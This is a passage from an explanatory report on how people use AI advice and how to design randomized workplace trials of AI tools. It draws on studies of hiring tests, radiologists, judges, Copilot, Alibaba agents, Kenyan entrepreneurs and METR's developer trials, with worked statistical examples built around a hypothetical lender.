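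The main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed. Half of the workers who left did so within 99 days, after their firm had paid for several weeks of training. The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, so the researchers could compare changes across locations. They estimated that the test increased the length of employment by about 26 percent, and the effect appeared to grow over time.

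Hoffman and colleagues then measured how often each manager overruled the test. Suppose three green and two yellow applicants compete for two jobs. A manager who hires one green and one yellow has passed over two greens for the yellow, which counts as two exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have produced six, the maximum, so the exception rate is 2/6, or 33 percent. The average rate in the data was 22 percent.

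Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, those whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired workers who stayed about 6 percent less time. If managers made exceptions only when they had better information, those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers. The test also helped less at locations where managers overruled it more. The estimated increase in length of employment was about 45 percent at a location one standard deviation below the average exception rate, but only 9 percent at a location one standard deviation above it.

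Another possible explanation is that some managers faced unusually weak green applicants. To check this, the researchers compared workers hired as exceptions with higher-rated applicants whom the same manager passed over but who started work in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 4 percent longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, though this estimate is imprecise. Passed-over greens stayed about 14 percent longer than reds hired as exceptions, and passed-over yellows stayed about 12 percent longer than those reds. These comparisons also have a selective labels problem, because they leave out applicants whom nobody hired, who may have been the weakest.

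Managers might also have accepted shorter employment in return for more productive workers. About a quarter of the workers had records of output per hour, and these showed no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive people. A harder problem is that the data don't include job offers. If a green applicant turns down an offer and the manager hires a yellow one, this looks like an exception. The main result held when the researchers looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this misclassification is less likely but still possible.

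The study is good evidence that many exceptions were mistakes. It doesn't show that a firm should hire strictly by the test, since none of the firms did so and some managers may have had useful information. Hoffman and colleagues also point out that a manager's judgment may be worth more in complex jobs.

### Radiologists who count evidence twice

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied how people combine advice with what they already know. They recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. The radiologists worked under four conditions: with the X-ray only, with AI predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. Some read the same patients' X-rays with and without AI. One group did so in sessions at least two weeks apart, to reduce the chance that they would remember their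 earlier answers.

Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers defined accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five experienced specialists. This avoids the selective labels problem because every patient has a score. But if the specialists share a mistaken belief, a radiologist who agrees with them will look accurate.

The AI had only the X-rays but was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. A formula that combined its predictions with the radiologists' own estimates would have been more accurate than 86 percent of them. In practice, seeing the predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18 percent closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. Giving radiologists the clinical history reduced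 their average error by 4 percent, so they had useful information that the AI lacked.

To explain this, the researchers estimated how much weight radiologists gave to each source. Their model uses odds, the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of AI evidence) + d × log(own odds)

The strength of the AI evidence is how many times more likely the AI's prediction is when the condition is present than when it is absent. A radiologist who combines this evidence correctly with their own assessment gives each a weight of 1. In the best-fitting version of the model, the weight on the AI evidence (b) was 0.26 and the weight on the radiologists' own assessment (d) was 0.88, so the radiologists relied much too little on the AI.

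Suppose a loan officer thinks an applicant has a 10 percent chance of default, which is odds of 1 to 9. The tool then gives a warning that is four times as common for loans that default as for loans that don't. The correct odds are now 4 to 9, or a 31 percent chance. An officer who weighted the information as the radiologists did would say 17 percent.

Giving the AI too little weight would make it less useful, but not harmful. The harm came from people mistakenly treating the AI's evidence as independent of their own. If the officer's estimate and the tool's warning are both based on the same unpaid tax bill, the warning adds nothing new, so the correct answer is still 10 percent. An officer who goes up to 17 percent has counted the bill twice. People can therefore give AI too little weight in general and still react too strongly in particular cases.

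Decision makers can react to AI advice in the wrong direction. Suppose a radiologist sees strong signs of disease on an X-ray, and the AI gives a probability of 30 percent. That is high for an average patient but low for someone whose X-ray looks like this one, so the radiologist should become less confident that the disease is present. A radiologist who compares the 30 percent with the average patient will become more confident instead. When the AI's predictions were between 20 and 60 percent, radiologists raised their estimates on average, although correct reasoning would have lowered them.

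Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best system would leave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. Few cases would go to a radiologist with AI help, although many more would if radiologists combined the evidence correctly. This is a forecast from the experimental data, and nobody tested such a system on real patients. Radiologists who received only the cases the AI passed on might read them differently.

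Although accuracy did not improve on average, 48 percent of the radiologists became more accurate with AI. The researchers did not preregister their model of how radiologists weigh evidence, so that model is less secure than the average result.

### Judges who return to old habits

A study of radiologists over a few sessions can't show whether people's use of advice changes over the years. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, followed Kentucky judges for longer, using records of more than a million criminal cases. A 2011 law required the judges to consider a risk assessment when they set bail. Their bail decisions changed considerably, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly, and both changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial rose. An evaluation that ended soon after the law took effect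 would have overstated its lasting influence. Because the law applied to the whole state, the results depend on comparisons over time, and other changes in those years may have contributed to them.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found a similar decline in Virginia, where a sentencing tool lost influence over time. But the hiring test's effect grew over time, perhaps because managers learned to use it. The lender therefore can't tell from the first few months whether the effect will grow or shrink. It could repeat the comparison every six months for as long as it keeps some officers without the tool.

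In Virginia, judges tended to be more lenient than the tool recommended for some defendants, depending on their age, employment and marital status. They gave Black defendants longer sentences than it recommended. Other judges overrule advice for better reasons. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Angelova and colleagues (2025) studied 62 judges and found that some outperformed the algorithm. These judges were less likely to release defendants in cases involving violent charges or aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, a weak predictor of misconduct. A lender could look for similar patterns by recording why officers reject the tool's advice, and then allow more discretion where their reasons predict repayment. It would still have to account for the missing repayment outcomes of refused applicants.

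Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the effects are modest overall, but one meta-analysis they cite suggests a larger effect on incarceration. It combined 22 observational studies and estimated an odds ratio of 0.63. If courts would otherwise have jailed 40 percent of defendants, this would lower the share to about 30 percent. However, more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, and the only randomized field trial in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review is the one in Dane County.

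The review also found no sign that judges rely too much on algorithms. Judges often overrule them, and in one laboratory study people changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing algorithmic advice. But most of the tools were simple scores based on a few facts about the defendant. A language model can argue fluently for its recommendation, which may persuade people more than a score does, even when the recommendation is wrong. In one experiment, management consultants did make mistakes by following AI. The evidence from courts is therefore a weak basis for predicting how people will use newer systems.

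### Outcomes for children and patients

Some trials follow the people affected by the decisions. In a trial with a sample of 4,681, Grimon and Mills (*Better Together?*, 2025) randomized whether child-protection workers had an algorithm's support when deciding which reports to investigate. With the algorithm, child injuries fell by 29 percent, and there were fewer maltreatment-related hospitalizations, especially among disadvantaged groups. Child-protection agencies also placed fewer Black children under surveillance.

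Hospital records are a useful outcome here because a child can go to hospital whether or not the workers investigate, while the agency's own records of maltreatment would depend on whom it chose to investigate. Hospital visits are still an imperfect measure, since an investigation may make parents more or less willing to seek care.

The 29 percent estimate is probably not very precise, because serious injuries are rare. Suppose half the sample had the algorithm's support and 4 percent of children would otherwise have been injured. The algorithm would then have prevented about 27 injuries, with a margin of error of about 24, so the true reduction could be from 3 percent to more than 50 percent. Even a 3 percent reduction might justify a cheap tool, but a government should not plan on a 29 percent reduction everywhere.

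Grimon and Mills found that, besides following the scores, workers paid closer attention to other information that the algorithm emphasized. This may be why advice helped them more than it helped the radiologists, although the tasks and tools also differed.

The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI in breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice in Sweden. In the other group, AI scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of these mammograms, and two read those with the highest risk score. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported in *Screening Performance and Characteristics of Breast Cancer Detected* that radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, and did 44 percent fewer readings.

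Finding more cancers does not necessarily benefit patients, because some cancers would never have caused harm. A better test is whether fewer women are later diagnosed with cancers that screening missed. In *Interval Cancer, Sensitivity, and Specificity*, Gommers and colleagues (2026) counted cancers diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last one, and found 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance that an increase of less than 20 percent would be acceptable, and the interval's upper limit met that standard. But the trial did not establish that AI reduced missed cancers, and it was not designed to measure deaths.

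MASAI supports, at most, the claim that Swedish clinics can use AI to save radiologists' time without missing many more cancers. The trial introduced AI and changed the number of readers at the same time, so its result applies to the two changes together. It had no group in which AI decided alone, so it can't show whether the remaining radiologists are necessary. The Penda trial of a language-model adviser has the same limitation. It found no clear benefit for patients, perhaps because treatment failure was rare, but the advice may also have been poor or clinicians may have used it badly.

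### What an average across experiments means

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. But they performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone.

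These results are compatible, and both also hold for the lender. Its officers make 300 errors without AI and 260 with it, while the tool alone makes 240. The headline "humans and AI do worse together" would apply to the lender only if it were willing to let the tool decide, and would be a poor reason to take the tool away from the officers.

The averages also cover very different tasks. Combinations tended to beat both the person and the AI where the person was better alone, and to do worse than the AI where the AI was better alone. They did worse at choosing between options than at creating something. A firm should therefore look at experiments on decisions like its own. Most of the experiments were also brief and used tasks without real consequences, so they may not predict how staff behave after a year of use.

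The models in these experiments are now old. The radiologists used an algorithm published in 2019, and the risk tools in courts are simpler still. Their performance alone is weak evidence about current systems. The findings about people, such as their tendency to count the same evidence twice or to overrule a test without good reason, may hold for longer. These tendencies could also change if staff learn that newer models are more reliable, so an evaluator should measure them again when the model changes.

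How people use advice matters more as models improve. Suppose the lender buys a new model that is right in 180 of the 200 disagreements instead of 130. The new model alone would make 140 errors. Officers who still switch to its answer half the time, at random, would make 220. That is fewer than the 270 they would have made with the old model, but overruling the model now adds 80 errors instead of 30.

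## Randomizing access to an AI tool at work

Randomly assigning access to an AI tool removes selection bias on average, but the result still depends on the trial's design. The employer has to choose what to randomize, what the comparison group gets, whom to recruit, which outcome to name in advance and how long to wait before measuring it.

### Applications, officers, teams or branches

The lender could assign the tool by application, officer, team or branch.

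| Unit | Advantage | Risk | Sign of a bad choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Compares each officer with themselves, so differences in skill cancel | Officers apply what they learn from the tool to applications without it | Decisions made without the tool drift toward its recommendations |
| Officer | Captures changes in how an officer works | Officers share the tool or its advice with colleagues | Officers without access start using it |
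| Team | Keeps sharing between close colleagues within one group | There are fewer units to randomize | The two groups had different default rates before the trial |
| Branch | Includes the effects of new procedures and of applicants who switch officers | Chance differences between a few branches can be large | Leaving out one branch changes the result |

Randomizing by application suits a risk score that officers glance at for a few seconds. It works badly if the tool changes how they spend their day. Suppose the tool saves ten minutes on each application it is used for, and officers spend that time checking the applications without AI help. Decisions with and without the tool could then improve equally, and the trial would find no effect.

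Companies have randomized access to the same product in different ways. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyzes three trials of GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. Accenture randomized individual developers. An unnamed electronics manufacturer randomized when each team got access. Microsoft randomized 616 developers individually and another 1,130 by team, with an average of about six people per team.

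Larger units make a trial less informative than its number of participants suggests. Officers in the same branch share a manager and a local economy, so their results tend to be similar, and a second officer from one branch adds less information than an officer from another branch. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this similarity as the share of the variation in results that lies between branches. If the lender randomizes branches with m officers each, then

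effective number of officers = actual number / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 40 branches of 50 officers each and a ρ of 0.05, the denominator is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, so the 2,000 officers provide as much information as about 580 independent ones.

An analyst who ignores this will report a standard error that is too small by a factor of √3.45, or 1.86. A tool with no effect would appear statistically significant about 29 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. Adding officers at the same branches hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 800 independent officers (40 / 0.05). Spreading the same 2,000 officers over 80 branches would raise the effective number to about 909.

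The same caution applies to trials with millions of observations. The data from Alibaba's customer service trial cover 2.56 million chats, but the company randomized 5,940 agents, so Ni and colleagues calculated their standard errors by agent.

### What the comparison group has

A trial measures a tool's effect relative to whatever the comparison group has. If that group gets nothing, part of the effect may come from receiving attention or being prompted to think about one's work. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, tried to avoid this in a trial of an AI adviser for small businesses in Kenya. They gave the comparison group business training guides, which earlier research had found people rarely read. Both groups received help and regular reminders to use it, so both had some reason to reflect on their business and to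 report good news. The match is imperfect because a conversation with an AI adviser may raise more enthusiasm than a written guide.

The most useful comparison for a firm is usually with its existing practice. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, ran randomized experiments with millions of users and products at a cross-border online retail platform. A listing of the study under another title, *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (2026), reports seven workflows. The effects on sales ranged from no detectable change to a rise of 16.3 percent, depending on how much AI added to what the firm already did. These realized results are stronger evidence than opinions about the tool, but higher sales do not establish higher profits or better decisions by anyone at the firm.

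A vendor can make its tool look better by choosing a weak comparison. A lender that already has a statistical credit score should compare loan officers who have the score and the AI with officers who have only the score. If it is choosing between the AI and a training course, the comparison group should get the course. In the startup trial by Kim and colleagues, both groups had AI, so the trial tested the effect of the workshops.

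Promising the comparison group access later makes it easier to persuade staff to take part, but it limits the time for measuring a difference. At the electronics manufacturer, every developer had access within about six weeks.

### When people don't use the tool

Some people with access to a tool ignore it, and some people without access find a way to use it. Suppose the lender offers AI to a random group of officers, and the offer raises by 3 percentage points the share of applicants who get a loan and repay it. Sixty percent of the officers who got the offer use the tool, and so do 10 percent of the others, who borrow a colleague's login.

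Because chance formed the groups, they should contain the same mix of people. About 10 percent of officers use the tool with or without an offer, 40 percent never use it, and the remaining 50 percent use it only if they get an offer. The offer can change results only among this last group, so

3 = 0.5 × effect on officers whom the offer moved to use the tool

The effect on them is 3 / (0.60 − 0.10) = 6 points. Economists call this the local average treatment effect and estimate it using the random offer as an instrumental variable.

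The calculation assumes that the offer affects lending only through use of the tool and doesn't discourage anyone from using it. The first assumption fails if the offer comes with a training course that helps officers whether or not they use the AI. If the course alone adds 1 point for everyone, the effect of the tool is (3 − 1) / 0.5 = 4 points.

A lender that plans to make the tool available without requiring it should expect an effect of about 3 points, as long as use stays similar. The 6-point figure is the effect for the half of officers who responded to the offer. Neither figure predicts the effect of making the tool compulsory, since the 40 percent who never use it may have good reasons not to.

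Comparing users with non-users, rather than the randomly assigned groups, brings selection bias back into the trial. Cui and colleagues also estimated Copilot's effect without random assignment, by comparing how developers' output changed once they adopted it. At Accenture this gave a gain of 53 percent, compared with 18 percent from random assignment. At Microsoft it gave 8 percent, compared with 27 percent. The estimates from random assignment are imprecise, so chance may explain part of these gaps. But the gaps go in opposite directions, so an analyst could not have corrected both companies' figures with the same adjustment.

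At Alibaba, agents with access used the assistant's suggestions in 29 percent of their chats on an average day, and 18 percent of them never used it. Ni and colleagues estimated that using the suggestions in every chat rather than none would cut the time needed to identify a customer's issue by 27.6 percent, compared with 7.9 percent for being given access. It would also raise customer ratings by 0.184 points, about four times the effect of access. These estimates for full use involve some extrapolation, because only about 6 percent of agents with access used the assistant in every chat. Ni and colleagues found no significant effects on the main outcomes among agents who had access but never used the assistant, which supports the assumption that access affects outcomes only through use.

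Low use also makes an effect harder to detect. If an offer moves only half of the officers to use the tool, the average effect of the offer is half as large, and the lender needs four times as many officers to detect it. In general, the lender needs 1/p² times as many, where p is the difference in use between the groups. Two weeks into the Microsoft trial, only 8.5 percent of the developers with access had signed up, and 0.5 percent of the comparison group had access for other reasons. With that 8-point difference, Microsoft would have needed about 156 times as many developers as with full use. Two reminder emails in February 2023 raised the share to 42.5 percent within two weeks. Accenture added a training session and asked managers to encourage use of the tool, and more than 60 percent of its developers with access adopted it.

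### The smallest effect a trial can detect

Cui and colleagues studied 4,867 developers across the three companies. They estimated that using Copilot increased the number of pull requests a developer completed each week by 26.08 percent. A pull request is a piece of code that a developer submits for colleagues to review and add to a project. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 6 to 46 percent. An increase at the low end might barely justify the effort of introducing the tool, while one at the high end would change how many developers a firm needs.

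Statistical power is the probability that a trial will find a significant effect if there is one, and researchers usually aim for 80 percent. An estimate is significant at the 5 percent level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates vary by chance around the true effect, and 80 percent of them are higher than the true effect minus 0.84 standard errors. The true effect must therefore be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors for 80 percent power. The standard error for Copilot is 10.3 percent, so the true effect would have to be at least 2.8 × 10.3, or about 29 percent.

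The estimated effect is smaller than this. If Copilot's true effect were 26 percent, a repeat of the trial at the same size would fail to reach statistical significance about 28 percent of the time. Trials with low power also tend to exaggerate the effects they find. With a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, only estimates above about 20 percent are significant. If the true effect were 10 percent, 16 percent of such trials would find a significant gain, and their estimates would all be at least twice the true effect.

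The estimate is this imprecise, even with nearly 5,000 developers, because output varied greatly from week to week, many developers didn't use the tool, and the comparison periods were short. Cui and colleagues weighted each company's result by its precision, and the table shows the weights implied by their standard errors.

| Company | Effect on pull requests | Standard error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
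| Microsoft | 27% | 13 | 64% |
| Accenture | 18% | 19 | 30% |
| Electronics manufacturer | 54% | 43 | 6% |

The manufacturer had 3,054 developers, more than the other two companies combined, but received only 6 percent of the weight in the combined estimate because the difference in access lasted only briefly. Accenture had abandoned another experiment after layoffs affected 42 percent of the participants. Including that experiment lowers the combined estimate to 21 percent, with a standard error of 9.9.

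The lender can do this calculation before the trial starts. Its break-even effect is 1.2 percentage points, so the standard error should be no larger than 1.2 / 2.8, or 0.43 percentage points. If the planned trial can't achieve that, the lender should enlarge it or find a more precise outcome.

### Who takes part

Random assignment makes the groups comparable with each other but doesn't make the participants representative of other staff. Alibaba limited its trial to agents with less than a year in the job. Agents with low ratings before the trial gained the most from the assistant. Customers of the highest-rated fifth of agents became less satisfied and more often came back with the same problem.

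Ni and colleagues suggest that the assistant disrupted the top agents' routines. Agents handle several chats at once. When top agents used the assistant, they spent longer away from each chat and replied more slowly, and more of their customers contacted Alibaba again within ten minutes. If experienced agents resemble the top fifth of new ones, the average effect across all of Alibaba's agents could be worse than the trial's result.

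A similar difference could mislead the lender. Suppose the tool prevents 60 errors per 1,000 applications for weak officers and adds 20 for strong ones. If weak officers make up three-quarters of the volunteers but a quarter of all officers, the trial would find 40 fewer errors per 1,000, yet giving everyone the tool would not change the average error rate. The lender can check for this problem by comparing the volunteers' past default rates and experience with those of the other officers.

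Otis and colleagues recruited their Kenyan entrepreneurs through Facebook. According to their online appendix, the advertisement did not mention AI, so it should not have attracted people especially keen on it. Before assigning anyone, the researchers required participants to complete three surveys over about three months, which removed people who were likely to drop out. Of the remaining 640, 97 percent completed all four surveys after the trial began. The result therefore applies to unusually persistent people. The median participant was also only 26, had a college degree and had run a business for one year.

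### Naming the outcome in advance

A trial can record dozens of outcomes, which makes false positives more likely. If a tool has no effect on any of ten independent outcomes, the chance that at least one will still be significant at the 5 percent level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Researchers can guard against this by registering the main outcome before they see any results. Under Innovation Growth Lab's *IGL CONSORT Checklist* (2026), researchers reporting a trial should give its registration date and say how they actually delivered the treatment and whether participants followed the protocol.

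The Copilot trials could be used to support different conclusions, depending on which outcome someone chose to report. Pull requests rose by a statistically significant 26 percent. Commits, the smaller changes that developers save along the way, rose by 14 percent, which was not significant. Builds, which turn code into a working program, rose by 38 percent, but at Accenture the share of builds that succeeded fell by 17 percent, possibly because developers were relying more on trial and error.

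Pull requests are a sensible main outcome because they are the closest of these measures to finished work. But the published version of *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* dates the registration to October 2024, after all three trials had ended, so it can't show that the researchers chose this outcome before seeing the data. None of these outcomes measures decision quality, since a developer can complete more pull requests for features nobody needs.

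### Persuasive answers and correct ones

Researchers often ask experts to rate people's work because the real consequences take too long to appear. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026) compared such ratings with correct answers in an experiment at Boston Consulting Group. They randomly assigned 758 consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and short training in how to use it.

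About half of the consultants did 18 tasks to develop an idea for a new shoe, such as proposing designs, dividing up the market and writing a press release. The researchers had chosen tasks that GPT-4 could do well. Consultants with AI completed 12 percent more of the tasks and worked 25 percent faster than those without it. Out of 10, graders gave answers a 4.4 from consultants without AI, 5.7 from those with GPT-4 alone and 5.9 from those who also had the training.

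The others had to advise a chief executive on which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet of financial data looked complete, but the right answer depended on details in interviews with company staff. The researchers had designed this case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without close human guidance.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
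| Graders' score for persuasiveness and coherence | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Graders who did not know the correct answer preferred the recommendations written with AI, even among those that were wrong. If the trial had used only their scores, AI would have appeared to improve the consultants' advice by 18 to 25 percent, when it made the advice less likely to be correct. The training appeared to reduce accuracy, but the difference between the two AI groups was significant only at the 10 percent level.

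The researchers picked a single case on which they expected the AI to fail, so the fall in correct answers doesn't measure how often AI misleads consultants. They also used the version of GPT-4 available in April 2023, and newer models can do much that it could not. The experiment still shows that many professionals didn't notice when a fluent answer was wrong, even though the case resembled their ordinary work.

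The same weakness affects a trial at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports on 791 professionals who spent a working day developing solutions to real product problems. They were randomly assigned to work alone or with a colleague, and with or without AI. Evaluators rated proposals from individuals with AI as highly as those from pairs without it.

The trial's strengths were that the problems came from the participants' own business units, several independent evaluators assessed the proposals, and the best ideas were good enough to enter the company's development process. But a high rating is a forecast of how well a product would do. Using several evaluators reduces the effect of one person's taste or carelessness, but it doesn't help if they all tend to favor well-written proposals. To find out whether the ratings were right, the company would have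 to develop both highly and poorly rated ideas and compare their sales.

The researchers also looked at separate stages of the work and found that AI mainly improved the ideas people generated and did little to help them choose the best ones. Choosing is the stage that most resembles the lender's decisions, so the study is better evidence that AI improves proposals than that it improves decisions.

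### Advice to entrepreneurs in Kenya

The trial by Otis and colleagues measured what happened to the businesses instead of using expert ratings. The researchers gave 322 of the 640 entrepreneurs access to a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp, which answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. The entrepreneurs asked about things like hatching chickens, paying for a bigger shop and keeping track of stock. About 85 percent used the adviser at least once, and the average entrepreneur with access received nearly 24 suggestions.

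The main outcome was an index of weekly and monthly revenue and profit, which the entrepreneurs reported in four surveys over about two months. The estimated average effect of access to the adviser was 0.05 standard deviations, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero (95 percent confidence interval −0.06 to 0.16).

The advice may still have helped on average. In a February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues equated the 0.05 with a 3.2 to 4.4 percent rise in profit and revenue. On that scale, the top of the interval is a gain of about 10 to 14 percent. The draft cites a review that found that in-person business training raised profits by an average of 10 percent. The AI adviser could be as good as such training, which costs far more, and this trial would probably not have detected it.

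The average also combined different results for stronger and weaker businesses.

| Performance before the trial | Effect in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval | Approximate change in revenue or profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the median | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | −8% |
| Above the median | 0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 | +15% |

Researchers who divide their data in enough ways will eventually find one group that seems to gain and another that seems to lose, so it matters whether they planned the division. Otis and colleagues registered their comparison of stronger and weaker businesses on August 21, 2023, before they gave anyone the adviser. They also planned to compare men with women, and frequent ChatGPT users with other people, and neither comparison showed a significant difference. Testing three comparisons increases the chance of a false positive, but the p-value for the difference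 between stronger and weaker businesses was still 0.03 after they corrected for this.

The evidence of harm to low-performing businesses is stronger than the evidence of benefit to high-performing ones. After correction for the number of main estimates, the p-values were 0.02 for the loss and 0.09 for the gain. Accordingly, the abstract of the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, says that high performers "may have benefited."

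The result also depends on how the researchers measured money. When they used a scale similar to logarithms, which gives more weight to percentage changes than to absolute amounts, the difference between the two groups shrank to 0.14 standard deviations (standard error 0.12), which is not distinguishable from zero. Otis and colleagues argue that this scale is unsuitable because it exaggerates differences between businesses that earn almost nothing. Their objection is reasonable, but we should be less confident in a result that does not hold on another common scale.

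To explain the split, the researchers analyzed the entrepreneurs' messages and descriptions of changes to their businesses. Stronger and weaker entrepreneurs asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. Among weaker entrepreneurs, 41 percent of those without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising, and access to the adviser raised that share by 12 percentage points. Lower prices and more advertising reduce profit unless they bring in enough new customers.

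Stronger entrepreneurs with the adviser more often described changes specific to their business. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the team's account for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, cites an internet café that began renting gaming accessories and a car wash that introduced a popular detergent and sold cold drinks to waiting customers. These entrepreneurs also used about 20 percent more uncommon words to describe their changes, which the researchers took as a sign of more tailored ideas.

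The evidence for this explanation is much weaker than the evidence for the split. The researchers developed the explanation after seeing the results, and the seven possible mechanisms they had registered, such as better management practices, showed no significant effects after correction. In the February 2024 draft, they had instead attributed the split to weaker entrepreneurs asking about harder problems.

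The figures on discounts and advertising also leave the cause of the harm uncertain. Among stronger entrepreneurs without the adviser, 55 percent mentioned one or the other, slightly more than the roughly 53 percent of weaker entrepreneurs with it. Discounts and advertising are therefore not limited to failing businesses. They may harm a weak business and help a strong one, or the harm may have come from something else. A new trial could test this by randomizing whether the adviser can suggest price cuts before it knows a business's costs.

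It is also unclear how much the comparison group already used AI. According to the article for managers, 80 percent of participants had never used a generative AI tool, but the study's table shows that 36 percent used ChatGPT at least weekly before the trial. If the table is right, the trial partly compared a tailored AI adviser with a general one.

The Kenyan pattern is the reverse of the one at Alibaba, where weaker agents gained and the strongest did worse. One plausible reason is that Alibaba's assistant suggested one reply to a narrow problem, while the Kenyan entrepreneurs needed good judgment to choose among many suggestions. However, the two trials also differed in their participants, models and outcomes. Anderson et al. (2026) have registered a similar trial with entrepreneurs in Kampala (*Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*), which could help show whether the pattern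 holds elsewhere.

### How long the trial runs

A short trial costs little and keeps the groups distinct, but it may end before people have learned to use the tool or grown tired of it. The Procter & Gamble participants worked with AI for one day. Agents in Alibaba's four-week trial were using the assistant more at the end than at the beginning, so the effect may still have been changing. The lender should distrust its result if use of the tool or the estimated effect is still changing at the last measurement.

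Two months may also have been too short to judge the effect on the Kenyan entrepreneurs. A price cut reduces revenue immediately, while the customers it attracts may take longer to come back and buy again. The loss among weaker businesses could be the start of a J-curve or of a lasting decline, and the trial can't show which.

In a longer trial, the comparison group has more time to find the tool elsewhere. Microsoft ended its trial earlier than planned, in April 2023, because developers without Copilot had started asking for it. By January 2024, 64 percent of that group had adopted it, compared with 76 percent of those who had access from the start. The vendor may also replace the model during the trial, and the result then averages the effects of two different tools.

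The lender could avoid part of this problem by, for example, randomizing access for six months, then giving the tool to everyone and tracking the loans from those six months for another two years. The comparison stays valid as long as officers don't also use the tool to manage loans they have already made.

The follow-up has to be long enough for the length of the loans. Suppose the tool leads officers to grant more five-year loans and fewer one-year loans, and borrowers with longer loans tend to default later. The default rate after one year would then fall even if just as many borrowers eventually defaulted.

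## When the trial itself breaks down

Microsoft ended its Copilot trial early because developers in the comparison group wanted the tool too. As AI becomes part of ordinary work, researchers find it harder to maintain a comparison group that doesn't use it. People refuse to take part, keep the tasks they most want AI for out of the trial, or use AI anyway, and the vendor may replace the model before the trial ends. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran into several of these problems when it measured how much AI speeds up software developers.

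### Developers who thought they were faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first trial, which ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen programmers completed 246 tasks on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. They listed bugs they wanted to fix and features they wanted to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Because the tasks were fixed in advance, nobody could make AI look productive by splitting work into smaller pieces, as can happen in a trial that counts pull requests.

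Tasks took 19 percent longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The developers had forecast that AI would cut the time by 24 percent, and after the trial they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Economists had predicted a cut of 39 percent, and machine learning researchers had predicted 38 percent.

The developers could tell long tasks from short ones, since their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they misjudged the difference AI made. A developer sees how long a task takes with AI but never how long the same task would have taken without it, so any belief about time saved depends on a guess. Some developers also found work with AI less of an effort, which they may have mistaken for speed.

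The result applies to early-2025 tools, mainly the code editor Cursor with the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so it is not evidence that current AI slows developers down. Becker and colleagues also warn that AI may have helped more on small new projects or unfamiliar code. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* reanalyzed the result, assuming that the effect varies between populations as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. On that assumption, repeat trials could have found that developers using AI took anywhere from 55 percent less time to 193 percent more, even if AI had not improved.

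The gap between belief and measurement is a reason to distrust other reports of saved time, including those from civil servants. Even an accurate report of speed can exaggerate the benefit. In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, who gave a median estimate that AI made them 3 times as fast but said it raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. One likely reason is that people use AI for extra work that would have taken a long time but matters little, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial.

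### Missing developers and missing tasks

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the results the following February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The trial had 57 developers, including 10 from the first, and more than 800 tasks.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
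|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
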